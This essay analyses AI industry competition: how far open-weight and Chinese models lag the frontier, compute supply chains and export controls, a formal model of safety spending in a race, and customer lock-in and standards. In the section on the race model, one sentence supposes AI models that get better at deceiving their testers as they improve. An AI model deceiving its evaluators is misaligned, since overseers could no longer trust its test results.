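Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model range from about three to seven months. Epoch AI measured the lag on the general index between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists newer results on narrower tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) estimated the lag using the Artificial Analysis index.

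| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, general index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, a statistical tie counts as catching up | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, the open model must score higher | 6 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
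| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Epoch's two figures for the general index come from the same data and differ only in what counts as catching up. The four-month figure uses a definition that is lenient to open models. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and the frontier usually takes nearly seven months to advance that far.

The size of the gap also depends on what is tested. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so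 the gap had narrowed. But no open model it tested had yet matched the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the best closed American models.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and open-weight developers may do this more. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that ratio, Epoch's four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The private results are also biased, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

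Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3 trailed by less than that average, since GPT-5.4 Pro had passed its score on 5 March, 4.4 months before K3 came out. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts K3 with Amodei's estimate in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind, and presents K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Amodei was talking about the most dangerous hacking abilities, and K3's strong results were on general benchmarks, so his estimate and those results could both be accurate.

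All these estimates look backwards, measuring how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that the forward-looking gap is much harder to estimate. The two gaps match if the follower improves as fast as the frontier did. Moonshot's best score rose by about 17 points in the year to July 2026. At that rate, Moonshot would need just under four months from K3's release to reach Fable 5's score, which is close to the backward-looking figure. If American companies could automate research and Moonshot couldn't, the time Moonshot needed to catch up would depend on its own slower progress, and a backward-looking lag would be little help in predicting it.

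### Is there one frontier or several?

A single score can hide large differences between tasks. Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored below 10 percent as recently as early 2026, so a company can rise from a very low score to first place on one kind of task within months.

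Rankings also depend on which tasks the index includes. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Epoch put Grok five points lower. Even Claude Fable 5.1, which led that index, ranked from first to ninth on the benchmarks in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to capture these differences by giving each model four abilities instead of one. It argues that a single scale of difficulty can't explain why some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. It also cites earlier work in which Epoch found a second dimension in benchmark scores and called it "Claudiness".

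The evidence fits one broad race, with some variation between tasks, better than it fits separate races. Models that do well on one hard test usually do well on others, and Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top of most lists. But for the argument about a runaway leader, a lead in AI research matters much more than a lead in any other task. On Vals AI's five-task test of AI research, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 35 percent and the previous leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 32 percent. That gap doesn't show a runaway lead, but this test is a better place to look for one than a general index.

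### How followers catch up

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay examines how a company with much less compute could keep up.

Copying published methods helps a follower avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a follower that learns a method on the day of release still has to train a new model, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving. The leader can also copy followers' methods, especially from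 open-weight models.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes this as a slow and expensive way for knowledge to spread among American companies, whereas Chinese companies poach one another's employees freely. Staff movement between countries favours the United States, where junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

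Distillation (training on a better model's outputs) probably helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass on the abilities of its own R1 model to smaller ones, but the skills transferred unevenly. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97 percent, and 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent.

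Epoch's essay offers a guess that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, which is not enough to close a tenfold gap. The follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The essay concludes that compute matters most for who can compete at the frontier, though it describes its evidence as "pretty limited".

The falling cost of any given capability helps companies that never reach the frontier. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the older Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both models solved every time. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday work is like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". A company four months behind the leader can still sell to customers who don't need a frontier model.

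### What public scores miss

Public scores cover only the models that companies let others test, and companies don't always release their best. Epoch lists safety, commercial and competitive reasons for holding a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave it to selected partners. The first model of that class available to the public, Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Epoch's September data don't include Mythos Preview, so OpenAI appears to lead between the announcement and Fable 5's release, though Anthropic may already have been ahead.

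Unreleased models make a lead hard to measure, even when nobody is trying to hide one. If every company is using internal models three months ahead of those it sells, the public index still ranks the companies correctly, but if only one company is, it could have a three-month lead that outsiders can't see. The argument for a runaway leader relies on automated research, which would begin with these internal models that the public index doesn't cover.

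Companies also release models with some capabilities blocked. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, weaker models produced about 4 percent of the output because Anthropic's system sent them the requests it flagged as unsafe. Vals AI found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and hacking. Public scores may therefore understate a leading model's capabilities most in the areas that governments worry about.

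Benchmarks also have a ceiling. When Fable 5 scores 88 percent on a test, a much better model can beat it by at most 12 points. Epoch's index reduces this problem by adding harder tests, but somebody has to write them in time. Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is. In January 2025, many people thought DeepSeek's R1 was nearly equal to OpenAI's best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They say that open models became capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow only with models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was less useful than its scores suggested.

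### Fragmented market or close race?

We'd expect frequent changes of leader both in a market that will stay fragmented, where each company's advances reach the others within months, and in a close race for a prize that nobody has reached yet. Suppose the first company to automate AI research completely will take everything, but none will manage it before 2028. Until then, the companies would go on overtaking one another much as they have since 2024. The 17 changes of leader are therefore weak evidence about which situation we are in, and DeLong's inference from a shrinking gap would fail even with a better measure.

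Lags that grow after the leaders automate more of their research would be better evidence that AI competition is winner-take-all. So far the lags show no clear trend. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months, in the period up to October 2025, to four months in early 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell. The lead GPT-4 took in 2023 lasted a year and wasn't decisive, but models did very little AI research then.

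## Who controls the compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and smaller cloud companies, some of which build competing models. Google, Meta and xAI depend less on rented chips, because they or their parent companies own large data centres. But all these owners get most of their chips from a few designers. Nearly all the designers use one Taiwanese manufacturer, which buys its most advanced machines from one Dutch company. First place among models has changed hands at least 17 times since early 2024, while the largest suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines have kept their positions.

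### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, which other companies design. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough, and three companies make nearly all of it.

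The table covers the rest of the chain. The design shares come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which counts shipments in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many simple calculations per second. The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share or count |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | One supplier |
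| Fabrication | TSMC | Most advanced AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three main suppliers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 65.5%, 21.6%, 5.0%, 4.9% and 2.9% (late 2025) |
| Chip ownership | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% between them (late 2025) |

The design shares give an HHI of about 4,800, roughly that of a market with two equal firms. But the shares are approximate. Epoch AI, which tracks the same market, warns that most chip companies don't disclose their sales and that its estimates are often quite uncertain. The unit also ignores differences in memory and software, which can matter as much as raw speed.

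The same five companies held 63 percent at the start of 2024, so ownership has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Nvidia depends on these buyers too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

The largest AI data centers change rank, much as the models do. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle drew about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that sites built for Amazon, Microsoft,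 Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) have each held it.

### Rivals with the same suppliers

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing describes its dependence on others for compute in unusual detail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total for the named deals at roughly $800 billion. These are the five largest deals with a stated amount.

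| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Does it build rival models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | About $161 billion | No |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes |
| Google | Google's TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium, among others | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Yes |

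Anthropic calls its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports. Amazon owns about 9 percent of the company. Anthropic now runs work on Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre, and SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Microsoft supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic.

If an earthquake or a blockade stopped chip production in Taiwan, it would hurt nearly every developer at once and might not change their ranking much. A shared supplier that favoured one developer, however, could change the ranking. Anthropic's S-1 filing lists its dependence on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that cloud companies might put their own models first when they set prices or allocate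 capacity. Its contract with SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, looks most exposed to this kind of favouritism. From early 2027 either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could withdraw capacity for which Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes the general point that customers may have several models to choose from that all run on the same cloud or the same supplier's chips. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to how many companies could stop one from running.

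Custom chips reduce this dependence at one step, chip design. Google's own TPUs provide about three quarters of its compute, whereas the other large cloud owners rely mainly on Nvidia. Anthropic uses TPUs supplied by Google and Broadcom, along with Amazon's Trainium and chips from Nvidia and AMD. A developer that can run its models on all four kinds of chip has some protection if one designer raises prices or runs short, but much less if there is trouble at TSMC, which manufactures all four. Huawei's chips are a more complete alternative because Huawei relies largely on Chinese factories, but it has shipped few chips so far.

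### Why high costs leave room for several developers

Epoch AI puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

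Much of the spending on compute is a fixed cost. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a large developer can spread that cost over more revenue. Suppose, using invented figures, that developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and that each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Five developers of equal size could then break even. If the cost of staying at the frontier rose to $40 billion, only two could, and it would have to exceed $50 billion before the market could support only one.

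In real markets, price competition shrinks the $100 billion as more developers enter. But Google and Meta can pay for a losing model out of other businesses, and followers can copy some methods for less than the leader spent. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't yet exceed what a company can earn there. In the first half of 2026, it had about $10.8 billion left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, and it used at least $5.9 billion of compute on training, research and internal work. It also had to pay salaries, but it still reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter.

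Nor does the company with the most compute necessarily have the best model. These are Epoch's estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
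| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic was probably third, yet its Fable 5 led Epoch's capability index the following September.

Marciniak describes a loop that could still concentrate the field: compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more compute. This loop exists, but it works slowly. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and the median lead on Epoch's index lasted about seven weeks. A developer that earns a windfall from a good model will usually have lost first place long before the new chips arrive. It can rent capacity at short notice, but at a higher price.

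This could change if compute stops growing so fast. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, much faster than the world's total. That was possible because the frontier developers still use less than half of all AI compute. Epoch AI expects that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. After that, one developer could grow quickly only by taking chips that another wanted, and a lead in compute would be harder to overcome.

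### What export controls change

Because so few companies supply the essential parts, governments can shut a country out of much of the supply chain. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China. The United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls in December 2024, but in January 2026 it made Nvidia's H200 eligible for licensed sale while keeping newer chips off limits.

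China's shortage of chips looks severe. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, against Nvidia's 2.96 million. At that rate, Huawei would need nine quarters to match the compute that Anthropic alone was using at the end of that year. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own or rent abroad. It also doesn't show what Huawei would have shipped without export controls, which cut it off from TSMC and the best chipmaking machines but also gave it Chinese customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

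Even so, Chinese models have trailed by months rather than years, perhaps because copying and distillation let followers use less compute than leaders. If that is right, export controls do more to limit how many people Chinese developers can serve than to keep them from building a good model. Automated research could make compute more important, since a company can use only as many AI researchers as its chips can run.

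If export controls lengthen the American lead, they weaken the case for testing less, because American developers have more time to test before a Chinese rival catches up. But the controls don't affect OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, since both can buy the same chips. A developer that skips tests because of a domestic rival will face the same pressure however well the controls work.

### Compute for research, safety and customers

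A developer has to divide its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, and none of the three gets enough. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and Epoch AI finds that worldwide demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute for paying customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66 percent for training, research and internal work. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Neither company's figures separate safety research from capability research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible the next year.

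People who say that safety work makes a developer lose its lead usually assume that the compute would come out of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that it can also come out of the compute used to serve customers. Every new capability then arrives on its original date, but customers get less service. Which source hurts customers less depends largely on how much they stand to gain when frontier research ends and frees its chips.

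The lost revenue would be large, however. Each dollar of compute that Anthropic used to serve customers in the first half of 2026 brought in nearly $7 on average. And while extra chips let a developer run more automated safety tests at once, they can't shorten a test that needs outside experts to spend three weeks with a model.

### When cheaper compute makes a race more dangerous

It might seem that cheap compute would ease this conflict, because a developer could afford both speed and safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when that is true. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

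performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves results. The important quantity is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one.

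A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets the whole prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and harms everyone. Each developer therefore wants some safety, but lowers its chance of winning whenever it moves compute from performance to safety.

Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both of its purchases. Safety changes by a factor of

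2^(α − θβ)

With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, so the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16 percent even though the developer uses twice as much compute for safety. With θ at 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical developers can also change how they split their compute. A higher price for everyone makes the race safer if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and more dangerous if it is smaller.

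Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety scores on some benchmarks improve steadily with compute, but they acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance does. θ may be low or even negative for a company whose customers refuse to buy unsafe products, as with self-driving cars. It would be high for a company whose models get better at deceiving their testers as they improve.

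A large enough subsidy to a single developer can push the probability of a disaster as low as one likes, because rivals become practically unable to compete and the favoured developer can turn to safety. A small subsidy may raise it. If safety gets much harder to achieve as performance improves, a moderate subsidy does less harm when it goes to the more productive developer, because its larger lead relieves some of the competitive pressure, but giving no subsidy can be better still.

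Supporting the more careful developer doesn't reliably help either. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers disagree strongly enough about how hard safety is. But if the careful developer simply fears a disaster more, subsidising its rival is often safer, because the rival would cut safety spending much more than the careful developer would if it fell behind.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one round, no developer can enter or leave, and the size of the prize doesn't depend on how good the winning system is. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many combinations of values but didn't prove them. The result about large subsidies seems hardest to apply to today's industry, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others each back several competing developers at once. This is closer to making compute cheaper for everyone,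 which makes the race safer only if θ is low.

### Compute as a place to enforce a rule

A government enforcing a common rule could track chips more easily than ideas. According to research Gan cites, compute can be detected and counted, on-chip monitoring could verify limits on large training runs, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Outsiders can already see the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their construction using satellite images and permits.

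Concentrated ownership would make enforcement easier, since a rule that bound only five American companies would cover about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Those companies could refuse capacity to a developer that had skipped a required test. But some of them would be policing their competitors, so a regulator might need to do the inspections. Gan also notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, which would make a required share for safety much harder to check than a limit on the size of a training run.

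Governments can sometimes restrict AI models without controlling chips. In summer 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models, and it could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Control over compute would matter most for developers that ignore such orders or work outside the country that issues them.

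The two uses of compute policy conflict in China's case. American control over chips can help enforce a rule only while Chinese developers still want those chips. The longer export controls keep the chips from them, the more reason Chinese companies have to build a supply chain that Washington can't inspect or interrupt. If they succeed, a rule covering both countries would need Beijing to enforce its half.

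## Do customers and standards settle on one supplier?

Business customers haven't settled on one supplier. In early 2026 the largest seller of models to businesses had about a third of that market, and many of its customers could cut their spending at any time. Consumers lean more towards ChatGPT, but Google also has hundreds of millions of users. So a developer that releases a model a few months late will probably lose sales, but not the whole market. How much it loses depends on switching costs, meaning what a customer must spend to move to another supplier's model.

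### Who has the customers?

Anthropic has the firmest revenue figures because it is preparing to list on the stock market. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, so outsiders have to rely on its run rate, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

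Run rates are unaudited, and they can mislead when sales are growing fast. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion in March 2026, but its revenue for the whole first quarter was $4.73 billion. At that quarterly rate, annual revenue would be about $19 billion. The figures can both be right if sales were much higher in March than in January.

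Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, collected the other figures in this table from company disclosures, press reports and outside estimates.

| Developer | Revenue | Share of business use through APIs, April 2026 | Consumer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $33.24 billion, January to September 2026 | 32% | 722 million visits to Claude.ai, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | $25 billion a year (run rate), February 2026 | 25% | 900 million weekly users, February 2026 |
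| Google | – | 20% | 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app, late 2025 |

An API (application programming interface) is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. The three API shares give an HHI between 2,050 and 2,460, depending on how the remaining 23 percent divides. That is about as concentrated as a market with four or five equal suppliers. The consumer figures count weekly users, monthly users and visits, so they can't be converted into market shares. Most are also more than six months old.

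Even the business shares are weak evidence. Surveys of this market often come from vendors or their investors, and the results depend on which companies are included and whether the survey counts customers, requests or dollars. The choice of measure makes a large difference on Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open-weight models handled over half of the text there in August, up from 13 percent four months earlier, yet Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

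### What pulls customers together and what keeps them apart

Software markets often end up with one big supplier, for several reasons. Large firms spread their fixed costs over more customers. Users join the network their friends are on. Each customer's data improves the product for the next one. A customer that has built its business around a product finds it expensive to leave. A company that controls the app store or the operating system can also promote its own product to every user.

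Scale limits how many companies can compete in AI, but it doesn't determine which one wins. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend what a frontier model costs, and says three of them have little to show for it. That count looks too low now that some Chinese developers are only a few months behind on smaller budgets. A financial crash could still shrink the field. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms might absorb their failing rivals.

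Network effects are much weaker in AI than in social media. Furman told the Harvard Gazette that he needed to be on Facebook if others were, but he can use Claude while others use ChatGPT. He also said switching between the two has been relatively easy so far.

Control of distribution probably gets people to try a model, but it can't make them keep using one they consider worse. Microsoft has 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software, but by early 2026 it had sold only 15 million for its AI assistant, Copilot. By Besanson's figures, Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8 to 11.5 percent in six months. Google has done better. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025.

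In 2025, Anthropic made 47 percent of its sales through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Their cloud marketplaces also sell rival models, so a customer can change models without changing its cloud provider. This makes the market for models more competitive and leaves the cloud companies with more power.

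Many business customers also avoid committing to one supplier. IT departments have told Axios that they keep their budgets flexible so that they can change models, according to Newsbeast's *Το ατελείωτο «Game of Thrones» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Some install routing software, which sends each request from an application to whichever of several models suits it. Cheap open-weight models can then handle the easy requests while an expensive closed model handles the hard ones.

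Customers also have different needs. Anthropic had 54 percent of the market for AI programming tools in early 2026, but an analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* considers Claude uncompetitive as a consumer product.

Spending by Anthropic's customers shows some signs of lock-in. Those who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But they may be spending more because the models improved, not because it is hard to switch, and the figure doesn't separate the two explanations. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, notes that many customers have no long-term contract. It also notes that five customers provide about a quarter of revenue, which puts them in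 a strong position to bargain.

### When does a customer stay with an equally good model?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, worked out when a company would stay with its supplier even though a rival offered an equally capable model at the same price. Their model covers two periods. In the first, a deployer (a company that builds an application on someone else's AI model) adapts the incumbent's model and learns its quirks. In the second, an entrant arrives, and the deployer stays if

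k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

Q₁ is how much work the deployer has put into adapting the incumbent's model, and k is how much each unit of that work saves the deployer when it adapts the same model again. η₁ is the incumbent's openness, or how much it has published about its model and tools. Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, but the deployer can also reuse some of what it learned from the published material when it switches to the entrant.

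In one of the paper's numerical examples, k is 0.03. If the incumbent's openness is 0.3, the deployer does 10.4 units of work, its experience is worth 0.31, and it barely stays. If openness is 0.55, the deployer does 12.4 units of work and its experience is worth 0.37, but that isn't enough to keep it from leaving.

The incumbent's best strategy therefore depends on k. If k is low, it charges a high price, opens its model fully and lets the customer go later. If k is somewhat higher, it keeps the high price but publishes less. If k is very high, it can do better by cutting its price, because a customer that uses the model heavily will find it harder to leave.

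The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the deployer considers only its profit in the current period and that none of its private experience carries over to the entrant's model. When Xu and colleagues let some of that experience carry over, the incumbent had more trouble keeping the customer. They don't estimate k for any real product, though they suggest an experiment for doing so.

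The result assumes the two models are equally capable, so it doesn't directly cover a rival with a better model, but the same equations give a rough idea. If the incumbent in the example had published nothing, the deployer would earn 24 percent more by staying than by moving to an equal model. A better model would have to raise the deployer's profit by more than that for the deployer to switch. A few months of progress might be enough for a company selling a coding agent, but probably not for a shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours.

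### Does usage data create a monopoly?

A popular model produces more conversations to learn from, which could make it better and more popular still. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to find the point at which this loop would turn a market of equal firms into a monopoly. In words, their condition is

(new data ÷ data going stale) × sensitivity of demand to quality × effect of data on quality > penalty for falling behind

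They assume that customers choose mainly on quality and price, that every firm knows its rivals' capabilities, and that each firm's usage data stay private. If the left side is larger, a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market. If it is smaller, the lead fades.

The idea is reasonable, but the formula has problems. In a steady state, new data replace the data going stale, so the first term equals 1 however much data a firm extracts from its users. With the paper's values for four firms, the next two terms are 1.875 and 0.845, which multiply to 1.58, and the penalty for falling behind is 0.6. By the printed condition, this market should collapse into a monopoly, yet Zhang and Zhang present these values as a stable baseline. They also count the penalty as a stabilising force, although elsewhere in the paper it speeds up the decline of firms that are behind.

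In one simulation, a single firm raises its research investment by half and takes nearly the whole market within five years. Its three rivals never change their investment policies in response, though a real competitor such as Google very likely would.

The market evidence so far also points against a strong data loop. ChatGPT had by far the largest audience for years, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses, and Moonshot came within months of the frontier with a much smaller audience. The leader's data can also leak to rivals. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, those customers probably include AI labs that trained their own models on Claude's answers. A loop could still develop in coding, where users' corrections and test results are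 strong evidence of whether an answer was good.

### When the supplier competes with its customers

Anthropic sells its models to companies that make coding tools, and it also sells a coding tool of its own, Claude Code. It could favour its own tool by giving the others slower service, shorter context limits or fewer features. Economists call this foreclosure. In Besanson's model, the supplier gives its rivals worse service if

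I × M × S × (1 − S + R) > P × E × V ÷ Q

The left side is what the supplier gains by taking users from its rivals. I is how much the AI model matters to the application's quality, M is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and R is each rival application's share. The right side is the revenue the supplier loses when badly served rivals go elsewhere. P is the price of API access, E is the chance that a rival enters the market, V is how sensitive entry is to the quality of service, and Q is that quality.

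Suppose I is 0.75, M is 0.5, R is 0.05 and Q is 0.8, with Besanson's baseline values for the rest (0.15 for P and 0.5 for both E and V). The right side is then 0.047. The left side is 0.103 for a supplier whose application has half the market, so that supplier gains by discriminating. It is 0.036 for a supplier with a tenth of the market, which does better by treating everyone alike. A supplier that has always treated everyone alike may therefore start discriminating once its own application succeeds.

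Switching costs make this worse. Besanson shows that a supplier may offer equal service until other companies have built on its model, then lower the quality as far as it can without driving them away. It can also keep its best model for selected partners. That may be justified if the model is dangerous, but it also gives those partners an advantage, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether safety or that advantage was the main reason.

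The model has only one supplier and identical rivals, but businesses can choose from at least three big suppliers. Besanson concedes that routing software weakens a supplier's incentive to discriminate, and found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic was favouring Claude Code. The model is a reason to watch the coding market, but so far it doesn't describe how that market works.

### Two kinds of standards

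Interoperability standards let products from different companies work together. Safety-testing standards specify which tests a model should undergo and what counts as passing. Both affect competition, but a company gains from each in a different way.

The best-known interoperability standard for AI is the Model Context Protocol, an open convention for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024. Suppose a company uses 20 tools and wants to choose among three models. If every model needs its own connection to every tool, the company has to build 60 connections. With a shared protocol, it needs 23, one for each tool and one for each model, and adding a fourth model requires one more connection instead of 20.

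That makes switching easier, but the company still has to rewrite its instructions for the new model, repeat its own tests and learn where the model tends to fail. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the protocol makes more of the customer's experience portable, while knowledge of one model's quirks remains tied to that model. Anthropic may gain from wider use of AI tools, but it can't easily use an open protocol to keep customers from leaving.

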